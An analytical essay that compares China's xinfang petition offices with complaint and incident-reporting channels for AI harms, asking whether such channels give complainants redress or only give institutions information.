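# China's xinfang petition offices and public complaint channels for AI harms: why complaints become information and not redress

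## What a complaint channel can do for the person who complains and for the body that listens

China's xìnfǎng (信访, "letters and visits") system is a network of offices that take petitions, meaning complaints, requests or suggestions, from citizens by letter, phone, online message or visit. Under the Communist Party the practice goes back to 1949, according to Chen's *Petitioning*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary. Chinese government agencies received more than 10 million petitions in 2003, while the courts handled about 6 million cases, according to press reports summarised in *Chinese Petitioning System Offers a Dysfunctional Alternative to the Rule of Law* (2004), a note by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). People petition because they want something put right, but scholars dispute whether the offices exist for that purpose. Xu (2018) argued in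 *Are you informed?*, a master's thesis with fieldwork inside a provincial government, that the state uses xinfang to gather information, whereas earlier scholars mostly treated it as a way of settling conflicts.

AI incident reporting is much younger. Companies, regulators and volunteers record events in which an AI system harmed someone, or nearly did, mainly so that others can prevent a repeat, but they do not yet agree on what to record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and shows that some cover only harm that has already happened, while others include near misses. It also lists the purpose of incident reports as an open question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) answers that reports from developers and users help everyone learn, narrow the gap between what industry and government know,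 and let the two coordinate repairs. None of these benefits is specific to the person harmed.

Both arrangements collect bad news, often from the people who suffered it. They differ greatly in what they give back, but everyday words such as "report" and "complaint" make the difference easy to miss.

### One refused benefit

Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola when they decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola is a rule engine, which means it applies the written law as a series of checks. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied it with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. In one hypothetical failure they worked through, a government register holds out-of-date data on an applicant, so a check goes wrong. The caseworker trusts the program because it only applies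 the law, and an eligible person loses the benefit.

Suppose she writes to the city, says that the refusal is wrong and asks for the money. She has made a complaint, which is a submission by an affected person, or someone acting for them, that asks for something to be done. The core of the definition in the quality-management standard ISO 9000 is similar. ERA's *Complaint*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency that reproduces the standard's wording, describes dissatisfaction "where a response or resolution is explicitly or implicitly expected". A submission that carries no such expectation is a comment.

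An incident report records a harmful or nearly harmful event so that others can learn from it or act on it, and it may or may not request a remedy. The applicant, a journalist or the company that supplies Avola could write one. Even if the report led the city to fix the faulty check for everyone who applies next month, the applicant would still have no benefit.

Her case might never reach a public database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that a harm must pass through to be included. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definitions. Dramatic harms to vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims get through most easily. A refusal letter from a Dutch welfare office would probably be stopped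 at the second filter because it looks like ordinary paperwork.

Review means that a body with the power to change a decision looks at it again. In this city, staff sort complaints by department and pass each one to the caseworker responsible for the file. This counts as review because the caseworker has the final say on eligibility, but it is weak because the same caseworker made the original decision. An applicant who is still unhappy can go to the municipal ombudsman, who reports to the city council and whose investigations the municipality must cooperate with. The ombudsman mediates between citizen and city, which is useful but is not review in this sense. A civil court could decide the matter, but the applicant would need evidence, and the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights contained no error figures.

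Redress is a decision that changes the complainant's situation, such as a reversal, correction, payment or order. For this applicant, it means receiving the benefit, ideally with back payment for the missed months. A clear explanation of the refusal would not be redress.

That is narrower than the usual definition. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes redress as measures that address harm to individuals or communities from wrongdoing. Following UN human rights guidance, it includes restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, "satisfaction" (a public apology, for instance) and guarantees that the harm will not recur. Some of the paper's examples also meet the narrow definition. The Dutch government paid €30,000 each to families whom an algorithm had wrongly marked as benefit fraudsters, and UK exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm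 had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments. Apologies and promises about the future are harder to place. They may matter to the person who was wronged, but if they count as redress, a receiver can claim to have provided it by improving things for somebody else. The comparison with xinfang depends on that possibility, so the narrow sense is safer here.

Pi and Proctor sort the bodies that can provide redress into three groups. The first is companies, whose internal complaint procedures are usually the first place people turn and sometimes the last. Apple Card customers who suspected gender bias in their credit limits reported that no appeal worked. The second is courts, which can give binding answers but require time, money and proof that deter many people. The third group is state bodies that are not courts, such as regulators, ombudsmen and public complaint offices. Xinfang belongs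 to this group, whose members have widely varying powers. After police tried out Clearview AI's facial recognition software on images of possible abuse victims, Finland's data protection ombudsman could order that the victims be told and their data erased. The Dutch municipal ombudsman, as de Troya and colleagues describe the role, has to rely on persuasion.

### What the receiving body learns

Complaints also have an information function, which is to show the receiving body where problems lie, whatever happens to each complainant. This function matters because people notice failures that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

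Redress sometimes depends on combining complaints, because a body that does so can discover a wrong that no complainant could have proved alone. Pi and Proctor describe the hiring software of iTutorGroup, a company that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked like an isolated disappointment, and an applicant who had received only one had little to complain about. The pattern was visible only when the rejections were considered together.

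The institution does not automatically learn from complaints either. In the Dutch city nobody tracked error metrics for Avola, and de Troya and colleagues think staff may handle complaints one by one and never analyse them together. If so, the designers would not hear about a recurring fault, and the next applicant could also lose her benefit because of the same register error. A channel can help the complainant without teaching the institution anything, teach the institution without helping the complainant, or do neither. Pi and Proctor worry about the second case, and argue that collecting reports of AI harm remains passive unless someone connects it to prevention and remedy.

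### Drift, and two things that resemble it

Drift happens when a channel that promised redress comes to serve mainly to gather information. The refused applicant may find it hard to tell drift from two other situations, because in all three she files a form and nothing happens to her case.

One is a channel whose designers wanted information from the start. The adverse event reporting in the California report is of this kind. Its designers made the harmed person no promise, so there is nothing to drift from, and somebody who dislikes the result should ask why no other channel offers a remedy. (The wording on the form matters, though. People who see the word "complaint" will expect an answer.)

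The other is overload. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is a current example. The law requires it to investigate every complaint "to the extent appropriate" and to tell the complainant the outcome. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO received 39,721 complaints in 2023/24 and 42,881 in 2024/25, and that it forecast between 45,000 and 55,000 if the trend continued. In its summary of a public consultation, the ICO described its complaint handling as stretched to its limit, with the same finite resources and far longer waits than it would like. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reported that the office still lacked the resources for "unprecedented" demand. Up to this point the ICO's purpose has not drifted, because it still means to investigate complaints and report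 the outcomes, but people wait too long for them.

In February 2026, however, the ICO published new rules in its *Data protection framework*. Staff now weigh each complaint by the harm done, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, the office's strategic priorities and the public interest. They record some complaints "for information purposes only, without further investigation", though the office says every complaint helps it spot trends and emerging risks. It also plans to count complaints against each organisation and look more closely once the count passes a threshold. It has not settled on the threshold, and it says reaching it will not necessarily reopen individual cases. Boguslawski and Figueiredo (2026) concluded in *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* that complaints are now less likely to lead to an investigation.

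Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, threatened to sue. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO's approach* objects on principle that a complaint exists first of all to remedy an infringement of the complainant's own rights, and that the public interest is irrelevant. The groups called the new system a "digital bin" in Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*. The regulator replied that its initial sorting legally counts as an investigation and that it alone decides how to use its resources.

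The groups also point out that the ICO issued fewer than seven fines a year on average, against more than 220,000 complaints over six years. These figures are weaker evidence about redress than they seem, because a fine punishes the organisation without helping the complainant, and an organisation can hand over or correct her data without being fined. The share of complaints that end with data being handed over or corrected, before and after February 2026, would be much better evidence. The groups note that the ICO's impact assessment does not even estimate how many complaints staff will log without taking further action.

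Overload is the cause here, but a channel begins to drift when the receiver turns a shortage into a standing rule that recording a complaint counts as dealing with it. The ICO has done this for complaints about lesser harms. It has not done so for serious ones, since a case officer can still tell an organisation to release or correct someone's information. A rough test is whether extra money would produce more remedies, which suggests overload, or better statistics, which suggests drift.

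### Six questions for every channel

According to a summary by Shift, an organisation that works on putting the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into practice, a grievance mechanism outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with rights and a source of continuous learning under those principles. These are sensible aims, but the list includes both rights and learning, and the hard cases are those in which an office learns from complaints but neglects rights. The six questions below are plainer. They serve only this comparison, and no law or standard prescribes them. Readers can answer most of them from a statute, a procedure or a set of figures.

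1. Who may file, and about what? Some channels take submissions from anyone affected, others only from the company that built the system. A right to file is also worth little to people who do not know that an algorithm was involved. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and by Pi and Proctor's account the public learned of it in October 2018.

2. Must the receiver answer, and by when? A receipt with a reference number is not an answer. Nor is it enough that the rules require an "outcome", if the outcome can be that staff have filed the complaint.

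3. Can it order a remedy? Many receivers can only forward, recommend or mediate. The refused applicant then depends on the goodwill of the office that refused her.

4. Can the complainant appeal outside the receiver's chain of command? An unhappy complainant to the ICO can ask for a review, and a reviewing officer replies within 30 calendar days. That is quick, but the officer works for the ICO. A court does not.

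5. Who sees the data? The receiver may keep complaints to itself, pass them up to its superiors or publish them. Partial disclosure can be close to none: the Dutch city's public register of algorithms stated that officials had assessed Avola's risks, and left out what they found.

6. What does the receiver lose by recording a complaint, or by ignoring it? If complaints on file count against the official who files them, fewer will reach the file. If nobody penalises silence, silence is the cheapest response. The costs can be quite small and still matter. One participant in the Dutch study pointed out that caseworkers who depart from Avola's recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. Where that is so, a busy caseworker who agrees with the complainant has made extra work for herself, and one who upholds the refusal can close the file.

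## How the xinfang system was built and how a petition moves through it

People in China took grievances past local officials long before the Communist Party existed. Under the Western Zhou dynasty, about three thousand years ago, a commoner could stand on a "lung stone" to report a grievance to higher authorities. Chen also connects today's petitioning with Bao Zheng, a Song dynasty official famous for his integrity, and with the lasting belief that central leaders are better than local ones.

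### From Mao's letters to a national bureau

The Party's own version grew out of the "mass line", a doctrine Mao Zedong set out in 1943. Leaders were to collect the scattered ideas of ordinary people, turn them into policy, and then explain the policy until people embraced it as their own. Letters were one way to collect those ideas. By Xu's count, the General Office of the Party's Central Committee received 4,457 letters in 1949, 26,219 in 1950 and 346,865 in 1951. Mao's secretaries picked out the letters he ought to read, and every three months they reported to him on the subjects that came up most.

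The leaders were slow to create a separate office for this work because a new office meant more officials, and they feared "bureaucratism", their word for officials who shield one another and stop listening to the public. In 1951 the central government compromised. It told governments at prefecture and city level and above to put someone in charge of letters and open a reception office for visitors, but it did not let them hire anyone to do this.

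Chen found that *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, first mentioned the central letters office in September 1951, in connection with a thank-you letter to Mao from 161 families in Suzhou. That December, according to Xu, the Central Committee told local governments to stop encouraging such letters.

Xu argues that three purposes have shaped xinfang, each dominating at different times: gathering information, mobilising the public and resolving conflicts. Mobilisation became prominent in 1952 with the case of Zhang Shunyou, a worker who visited 27 offices in five months trying to report a suspected counter-revolutionary. The Party was then running campaigns against corruption and bureaucratism, and *People's Daily* attacked the offices that had sent him away. The campaigns now drew their villains and model citizens from petitions. Some complainants benefited. A delegation that the mayor of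 Tianjin organised in February 1952 spoke to 6,586 people and settled 3,421 problems. The mood was harsher during the Cultural Revolution (1966–76), and in 1968 *People's Daily* warned petition officials against "relaxing their class alertness".

Around 1980, petitioners mainly sought to clear the names of people the state had wrongly persecuted. Xu compares Tianjin, Wuhan, Xi'an and Hangzhou and finds that the number and subjects of petitions changed in step across all four cities. He takes this as a sign that the state, more than society, drives petitioning. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since the Cultural Revolution had left victims in every city, and they would have filed a wave of claims without any steering by the state.

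Leaders also rebuilt the organisation, opening a Party letters bureau in 1977 and another under the State Council, China's cabinet, in 1980. The two merged in 1986, and reforms in 2000 led to today's single national bureau. According to Xu, the offices turned towards conflict resolution and back towards gathering information between 1983 and 1999.

The State Council did not issue regulations on petitioning until 1995, and it revised them in 2005. CECC's *National Authorities Take Incremental Steps Toward Reform of Petitioning System* (2005) describes a system under attack from critics at the time of the revision, with petitioners often suffering reprisals. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the current Regulations on Petition Work (中共中央、国务院, *信访工作条例*, 2022), which took effect on 1 May 2022. These absorb the contents of the 2005 regulations, as China Daily (2022)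 reported. The 2005 regulations were a government decree, while the new ones begin with the aim of strengthening the Party's overall leadership of petition work (Article 1). They also reach beyond government agencies to cover Party bodies, legislatures, courts, prosecutors and state companies (Article 2).

In March 2023 the Party created a Central Social Work Department and put the national bureau under the department's leadership. Local Party committees already led petition work in their own areas (Article 9), so every office in the chain is under Party leadership.

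### One land petition, step by step

Suppose a county took a villager's woodland for a road ten years ago. She believes the county's natural resources bureau, which manages land, measured her plot wrongly and paid her too little, and she wants the difference.

The limits below come from the 2022 Regulations. They apply only if the bureau accepts that her claim belongs in xinfang, which is a real hurdle.

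| Step | Who decides | Time limit | Can that body overrule the bureau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and forwarding (Art. 22) | County xinfang office | 15 days | No |
| Notice of receipt (Art. 23) | The bureau | 15 days | It is the bureau |
| Handling (Arts. 31, 32 and 34) | The bureau | 60 days from acceptance, plus 30 if the case is complex | It can correct its own staff |
| Review (Art. 35) | The next body up | 30 days to ask, 30 days to answer | Yes, as its superior |
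| Second review (Art. 36) | The body above the reviewer | 30 days to ask, 30 days to answer | Yes, as its superior |
| Closure (Art. 36) | Nobody: offices stop accepting the same claim | None | No |

She can file online, by letter, by phone, by fax or in person. To file in person, she must go to a reception office at the level that has power over the matter or one level above it (Article 20), which in her case means the county or the city. Taking the petition higher is skip-level petitioning, and staff should dissuade, criticise or "educate" people who try it (Article 47). If her neighbours share the complaint and want to come along, they may send at most five representatives.

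The county xinfang office registers the petition and sends it to the natural resources bureau, the body she is complaining about, because the governing principle is that whoever is in charge of a matter is responsible for it. The xinfang office has no power to decide whether the bureau owes her money. Under Article 14 it accepts, forwards and assigns petitions, coordinates other bodies, checks on progress, analyses petitions for the leadership and makes recommendations. In an important case it can set a deadline for the bureau to report back.

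She would not reach a judge by going to Beijing either. The national bureau's own rules for receiving visitors (国家信访局, 2022) give its staff much the same tasks: they forward petitions, follow up on them, analyse them and report the important ones to central leaders.

If she accused an official of pocketing her money, the xinfang office would have to send her petition to the Party's discipline inspectors or the state supervisors. Article 30 forbids anyone to pass an accusation to the person or unit it concerns, but a claim for payment has no such protection. Article 28 requires officials with a direct interest in a case to withdraw from it, but this rule applies to individual staff, not to a whole bureau.

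The bureau also has five working days to object, with reasons, that the matter is not its responsibility. If several bodies are involved, they should agree on who takes the case, and if they cannot, their common superior decides (Article 24).

A petition can stall at this step. *民生领域信访问题集中治理* (People's Daily 人民日报, 2026) describes a wind-power project in Zunyi, in south-western Guizhou province, for which one county took woodland from villagers in another. A villager surnamed He and others petitioned about the compensation. The case involved several places and departments, none of which was sure how to pass it on, and for a time it made no progress.

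The first body with the power to pay the villager is the bureau that refused to pay her the full amount. If it takes her petition, it must hear her account, investigate and issue a written opinion that gives its reasons and the legal basis. It should support a claim that is factually clear and lawful. If it finds the claim reasonable but without a basis in law, it only has to give her an explanation. It may also mediate if both sides agree.

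Review is the first stage at which a body other than the one that gave the answer can change it. Local rules partly determine which body does the review. Under 陕西省人民政府's *陕西省信访事项复查复核办法* (2017), the rules for Shaanxi province, a petitioner unhappy with a county department's answer may turn either to the county government or to the same department one level up. 广东省自然资源厅's *广东省国土资源信访事项复查复核工作规程（征求意见稿）*, a draft for land petitions in Guangdong, offers the same choice. Both date from the older regulations. The choice matters because a county government that took land would be reviewing how much its own bureau paid for it, while the city-level department is slightly more removed from the decision.

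If she chooses the city-level department and loses, the Guangdong draft lets her ask the city government or the provincial department for a second review. That body may hold a hearing and, if it does, may publish its opinion. If every body uses its full time and none holds a hearing, officials take 180 days in total and she has another 60 to prepare her two requests, about eight months in all.

The reviewers' power comes from their rank, and the Regulations do not list the orders they can make. If the villager wins and the bureau still does not pay, the xinfang office can press the bureau, recommend improvements and, where the consequences are serious, recommend that a competent body hold someone accountable (Article 40). The recipient must state in writing how far it has followed the recommendation. Officials who refuse to carry out an opinion in a petitioner's favour risk punishment if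 serious consequences follow (Article 42).

If a petitioner loses the second review and repeats the claim on the same facts and grounds, no xinfang office or other body will accept it. Local officials must still counsel her, calm the dispute and help her if she is in hardship (Article 37).

A petition can move faster if it gets a senior official's attention. Under Article 18, leading officials should read letters, receive visitors and take personal charge of cases that have aroused strong feeling. They can quickly overrule a bureau. In Zunyi, the leaders of both counties took over He's case, the city's natural resources bureau followed it throughout, and the villagers received their compensation in full. The city also issued a trial procedure that sets out who forwards a petition and who is responsible for it. People's Daily reports that in Hunan province this year, 122 city and county chiefs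 met petitioners on more than 1,640 occasions and received over 5,600 people. These examples show that the power to settle a petition lies with leaders, but they are success stories that a Party newspaper chose to print, so they don't show how often leaders step in.

### Which disputes go elsewhere

The eight-month route, with its 60-day limit and two reviews, is only for claims that no other procedure covers. Under Article 31, the body handling a claim must first check whether it belongs in a court, with the prosecutors or police, in arbitration, in the Party's own appeal procedures or in an administrative procedure such as reconsideration, in which a government body formally re-examines an agency's decision and can annul or change it. Requests that an agency punish a breach of the law or protect someone's rights also go through a separate procedure. 上海市人民政府办公厅's *上海市信访事项复查复核办法* (2024),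 the current rules for Shanghai, explicitly allow a request for review only if the claim fits none of these procedures.

China's Administrative Reconsideration Law covers decisions on compensation for requisitioned property, including land, so a xinfang office should redirect a villager who disputes a recent decision to reconsideration. She normally has 60 days to apply for it and six months to sue. The petitioner in the example missed both deadlines by years, and officials could argue about whether her claim is a leftover matter or just a late one.

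Being redirected does not necessarily hurt a petitioner, because reconsideration and the courts produce binding decisions and xinfang on its own does not. But a petitioner who spends months waiting for the bureau's opinion may miss the deadline for suing, and she cannot then sue over the opinion. A 2018 judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court excludes the registration, forwarding and review of petitions from administrative litigation.

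Over the past two decades, the rules have separated petitions from court cases more and more strictly. CECC's *State Council Approves Amendments to Letters and Visits Regulations 'in Principle'* (2005) noted a press report that the 2005 amendments would exclude grievances about the judicial system. Article 28 of the current text requires officials to separate matters of litigation rights from ordinary petitions. A xinfang office forwards letters about lawsuits to the courts, prosecutors or police at its own level, and directs visitors with such complaints to the same bodies.

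Those bodies also handle petitions, so a complainant can end up back at the institution that disappointed her. At a national conference prosecutors held on petitions in August 2026, a deputy prosecutor general pressed them to resolve petitions about law enforcement and litigation within the legal framework, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP calls for unwavering law-based, substantive dispute resolution* (2026).

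In practice, leaders still take on disputes meant for arbitration or the courts when it suits them. People's Daily describes a group of retired workers in Shandong who had paid more than 600,000 yuan in social insurance contributions that their failing employer should have covered. On a strict reading of the rules, that debt probably belonged in arbitration or court. The city's petition officials thought a lawsuit was pointless because the company had no visible assets to enforce a judgment against. A city leader took the case and formed a team that included the local court. The team found tenants who owed the company rent, collected it and repaid the workers.

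### The campaign to bring petitioning under law

Since the 2022 Regulations, officials have been running a campaign to make petition work follow the law. Its slogan applies this to five areas: prevention, acceptance, handling, accountability and public order. The last concerns petitioners' conduct, while the other four mostly concern whether officials follow existing procedure.

Zhejiang presents itself as the pioneer, but the tasks it sets are routine. Qian and Xia (钱 and 夏, 2026), in *浙江纵深推进信访工作法治化*, list proper registration and notification, more accurate forwarding, acceptance of every petition according to law and strict separation of petitions from litigation. Registration matters because the later deadlines are of little use to a petitioner whose visit left no record. Failing to register a petition is already a punishable fault under the Regulations (Articles 43 and 44). Yet in August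 2026 a senior Zhejiang official told colleagues to carry out a further set of national measures on registering visitors (Legal Daily 法治日报, *坚决扛起信访工作法治化率先实践地使命担当 助推建设更高水平平安浙江法治浙江*, 2026). The additional measures suggest that the existing rules did not work everywhere.

Under the national petition bureau's 2022 measures on first-time petitions (国家信访局, *初次信访事项办理办法*), the first body to handle a petition is responsible for it. This should make it harder to pass a petitioner from one office to another.

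The campaign also tells xinfang offices to use their existing power to make recommendations. 湖南日报's *全省完善法治保障推进重点领域信访突出问题专项治理工作座谈会召开* (2026), a report on a provincial meeting in Hunan, says petition staff should use their "three recommendations" (on improving work, changing policy and holding people to account) to make the responsible bodies act. 信阳市信访局 (2026), the petition office of Xinyang, a city of about six million people in Henan, published the results of this work for 2025, when it publicly criticised units four times for stalling or going through the motions and passed on two leads for accountability. We can't tell whether four is few without knowing how many petitions stalled, but the figure does not suggest that a bureau risks much by delaying.

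Officials want to use individual petitions to fix wider problems, which a favourite phrase in Zhejiang describes as moving from solving one matter to governing a whole class of them. In Liuyang, a city under Changsha in Hunan, a villager told a visiting official that people had to carry water when the rains failed. Changsha's xinfang office searched for similar petitions, found that other places had the same problem, and had the responsible departments check remote and high-lying areas across the city. Here the information function worked as intended, and villagers who had never complained stood to benefit.

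None of this changes who has the power to decide. The xinfang office still forwards the land petition to the bureau, and a leader who takes a personal interest can still settle it faster than the procedure can. In October 2026 the head of Henan's political-legal committee, the Party body that oversees courts, prosecutors and police, visited the provincial petition office. He called for petitioning under law and for leaders to take charge of backlogged cases, as Li (李, 2026) reported in *坚定不移推进信访工作法治化 切实维护人民群众合法权益*.

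### What the official figures count

Each xinfang office must write an annual report on the number of petitions, their subjects, the bodies that attract the most complaints and what happened to the office's own recommendations (Article 41). It must send the report to the local leadership and to the xinfang office above it. The Regulations contain no provision on publishing the report, although it would be very useful to the public.

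National totals are hard to compare. Chen cites an official estimate of 890,000 complaints in 2021, while the press reported more than 10 million petitions in 2003. A fall of over 90% in the main channel for grievances would be extraordinary, and it is at least as likely that officials changed what they count.

The newest provincial figures come from Jiangsu, on the east coast, where people now lodge more than 60% of petitions online, Yang (杨, 2026) reports in *江苏省网上信访工作会议召开*. Since 2024, the number of online petitions that offices register has fallen by 22.96% compared with the period before, and repeat petitions online have fallen by 34.17%. Repeat petitions may have fallen more steeply because first answers improved, or because offices became stricter about refusing claims they had already closed. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

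The petition office of Beijing's Dongcheng district (北京市东城区信访办公室) reports in its *2025年法治政府建设年度情况报告* that in 2025 it achieved 100% timely acceptance and 100% on-time completion. It also reports that it sorted 89.62% of matters by law and directed them into the corresponding procedures, and that it resolved 41 difficult cases left over from earlier years. Only the last figure is about outcomes; a petition refused by the deadline also counts as completed on time.

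The procedures that receive the redirected disputes handle many cases. *1至8月全国各级行政复议机关办理案件77.2万件* (Qi 齐, 2026) reports 772,000 reconsideration cases for January to August 2026, or roughly 96,500 a month. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) counted 181,200 new first-instance administrative cases in the first half of the year, or 30,200 a month, up 3.73% from a year earlier. Stricter sorting may be moving disputes out of xinfang and into these channels, but confirming this would require following individual petitioners after an office turns them away and counting how many file elsewhere and how many give up.

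## What petitioners obtain and what the state learns

China's petition offices do not publish how many petitioners get what they asked for. The figure scholars and journalists quote most often, 0.2%, comes from a 2004 study by Yu Jianrong, a researcher on rural conflict at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state think tank.

### Two in a thousand

Yu (于建嶸, 2005), in *信訪制度改革與憲政建設*, explains that his team used questionnaires and long interviews to study people who had taken their grievances to Beijing, most of them farmers. The researchers also read more than 20,000 letters of accusation from around the country, talked to petition officials and stayed in the "petitioners' village", a cluster of cheap lodgings in the capital. The survey covered 632 petitioners, according to Human Rights Watch, which used it heavily in its 2005 report, *We Could Disappear at Any Time*. One person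 in 632 is 0.16%, so if the famous figure comes from the questionnaire, it probably rests on a single petitioner.

It is also unclear what that petitioner obtained. CECC wrote that officials address only 0.2% of petitions. *The Chinese Petitioning System* (2005), a web page that collects press reports from the time, contains several versions. In one, 0.2% of people solved their problems directly by petitioning. In another, only 0.2% had wanted to solve an actual problem, which looks like a garbled reading of the same result. Yu himself told the South China Morning Post that two in 1,000 received a reply slip, and that receiving one did not mean the problem was solved.

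Human Rights Watch reports that three out of 2,000 petitioners (about 0.2%) had their problems resolved, although elsewhere it gives the sample as 632. A New Hampshire Public Radio broadcast (2006) put the rate at 2%, ten times higher. Guo (郭宇寬, 2005), a journalist who had interviewed many petitioners, asked in the essay *用「面子」來解構信訪困局* how to define "solving" a petition, a question that people who quote the 0.2% figure rarely answer.

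The sample matters even more than the definition. Most people file their petitions locally. A villager whose county pays what it owes her has no reason to travel to Beijing, and a petitioner who wins in Beijing goes home, so a survey there mostly finds people whom other offices have already failed. Human Rights Watch notes that Yu's respondents had visited an average of six Beijing bureaus, and some as many as eighteen. About 63% had taken their case to a local court before petitioning.

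So the 0.2% figure means that among people still petitioning in Beijing in 2004, almost nobody had got a result there. It isn't the chance that a petition in China succeeds, but it is still a damning finding about the stage that petitioners see as their last hope.

Zhang Taisu, a legal scholar, drew a stronger conclusion from the 0.2% figure than it supports. In *中国人在行政纠纷中为何偏好信访？*, Zhang (张泰苏, 2009) compared it with the outcomes of lawsuits against government bodies. In 2004, plaintiffs won about a third of the cases that ended in a judgment. Plaintiffs withdrew about another third of suits, in many cases after reaching a satisfactory compromise with the agency. Zhang concluded that suing works far better than petitioning, and remarked that nobody had yet challenged the 0.2% figure. He argued that harder cases among petitions were unlikely to explain the gap, because petitions against officials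 far outnumber lawsuits.

That may be right about how hard the cases are, but it doesn't account for the difference in sampling. The court figure covers everyone who received a judgment, including those who won, while Yu's covers people who were still seeking redress. The courts had also failed many of Yu's respondents. Of those who had sued first, 43% said the court refused to take the case, and another 55% said it had not followed the law.

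### Better odds nearer home

Evidence from Shenzhen, the southern manufacturing city, is very different. In *The Critical Competence of Chinese Citizens*, Thireau and Hua examined 123 written grievances that the city's labour department received in 1996 and 1997. In 40% of cases, the department investigated, found the allegations wholly or partly true, and fined the employer or asked it to improve conditions. It found the allegations untrue in 3% and sent small numbers to mediation, arbitration, the courts or other offices. Thireau and Hua list outcomes for only a little over half of the letters.

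Even 40% is not quite a rate of redress, because a fine goes to the state and a request to improve conditions may not get the worker any money. The department was also ruling on private employers, over whom it had direct authority. The villager in a land dispute asks a government body to rule against itself or its subordinates, which is much harder to obtain.

Thireau and Hua leave success rates out of their main analysis for two reasons that apply to every study here. A letter can have political consequences even if the office ignores it and nothing changes for its writer. Also, studying complainants in Beijing gives a quite different picture of the system from studying the daily work of a local bureau.

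Officials claim much higher success rates. In 2005 the Ministry of Public Security ordered local police to deal with petitioners' complaints, and a month later it announced that 71.7% had been resolved. Human Rights Watch did not find this credible, partly because "resolved" does not mean that anyone accepted a valid claim. The police may have counted every closed file, including refusals. Carl Minzner, an American scholar of Chinese law, describes the same pattern on a national scale in *What Has Happened to Petitioning in China Since the 2005 Xinfang Regulations?* Authorities reported overwhelming success after the 2005 reform, but a later report by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences suggested that the central problems remained. Minzner concludes that xinfang rarely provides redress.

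The interviews that Human Rights Watch carried out cannot supply a better rate. It spoke to people who had kept going in spite of violence and official silence, and it says that they were a minority. Those who had won and those who had given up are both largely missing. What the interviews do show is that petitioning can leave people worse off than silence would have. Interviewees described ambushes, forced returns to their home provinces and, in some cases, torture. Yu's survey points the same way: Human Rights Watch reports from it that officials had beaten more than half of the respondents. (The incentives behind this violence come up in the next section.)

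In *Law and Finance in China*, the economists An, Danbolt and colleagues used provincial petition regulations from 1992 to 2014, rather than individual stories, to build an index of how effective xinfang is in each province. They checked the regulations for 52 features. Eight concern the speed of handling, 37 the support for petitioners (such as public hearings or accepting petitions in minority languages), and seven the rewards and penalties for petition staff. A province scores one point for each of 40 helpful features its rules contain and one for each of 12 harmful features they lack. This gave 519 yearly scores for 27 provinces.

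Industries that depend heavily on outside finance obtained more of it in provinces that scored higher on the index. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with an advantage equal to 12% to 18% of the average, and the link was stronger for private firms than for state-owned ones. The economists control for anything that affects a whole province or industry in a given year. They cannot rule out that provinces with careful petition rules also had better courts or banks, which would help finance-dependent industries most.

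The bigger problem for a petitioner is that the index doesn't measure outcomes. A province earns its point by writing a right to a hearing into its rules, even if it never holds a hearing. An and colleagues found that generous rules go with easier finance, but nobody seems to have measured how often people with grievances get redress across a whole province.

### What reaches the leadership

The evidence that petitions inform the state consists mainly of duties, documents and observation inside offices, and it includes no success rates.

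Besides answering petitioners, local offices report regularly to their superiors. According to Thireau and Hua, the system's official aims are to keep the authorities informed about society, prevent serious unrest, identify abusive officials, bring government and people closer together and, more recently, gauge public opinion to guide policy. These aims do not include a remedy for the petitioner, though one might follow from several of them.

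Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who has compared citizen complaints in China with those in the Soviet Union and communist Bulgaria, treats them as a source of intelligence for governments that cannot learn from free elections. He argues that citizens keep volunteering this information only while they expect something to come of it, so a government that never responds will eventually receive fewer complaints. If he is right, an office that gathers complaints has to settle some of them to keep getting the information.

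Chinese figures from around 2000 do not fit Dimitrov's expectation well. Ying (应星, 2004), in *作为特殊行政救济的信访救济*, reports that petitions to offices at county level and above rose from 4.79 million in 1995 to 10.24 million in 2000. They were still rising when Yu's respondents reported almost no success. Either people do not respond to failure as Dimitrov expects, or they were not judging their chances by the average success rate.

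The second explanation is more likely. Thireau and Hua found in local archives that some complainants got solutions they accepted, and they think these successes partly explain the growth. National politics mattered too. Li, Liu and O'Brien (2012), in *Petitioning Beijing*, used interviews and archives to study the wave of petitioners who came to the capital between 2003 and 2006. They think the populist style of the new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, raised petitioners' hopes and led to the wave. One veteran petitioner told them that the numbers depended on the central government's attitude. Apparently, people who hope for redress can keep complaining for some years even if they get little of it.

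Petitioners' trust does wear out. The CASS study found that many petitioners arrived in Beijing hopeful and that most had lost hope within a week. *农民上访与政治信任的流失* (Hu 胡荣, 2007) surveyed farmers and found that trust in government fell by one grade for each higher level of government that petitioners had reached. The survey does not prove that petitioning destroyed their trust, because some farmers may have petitioned higher levels because they trusted officials less to begin with. But we would expect this pattern if Dimitrov's argument is right.

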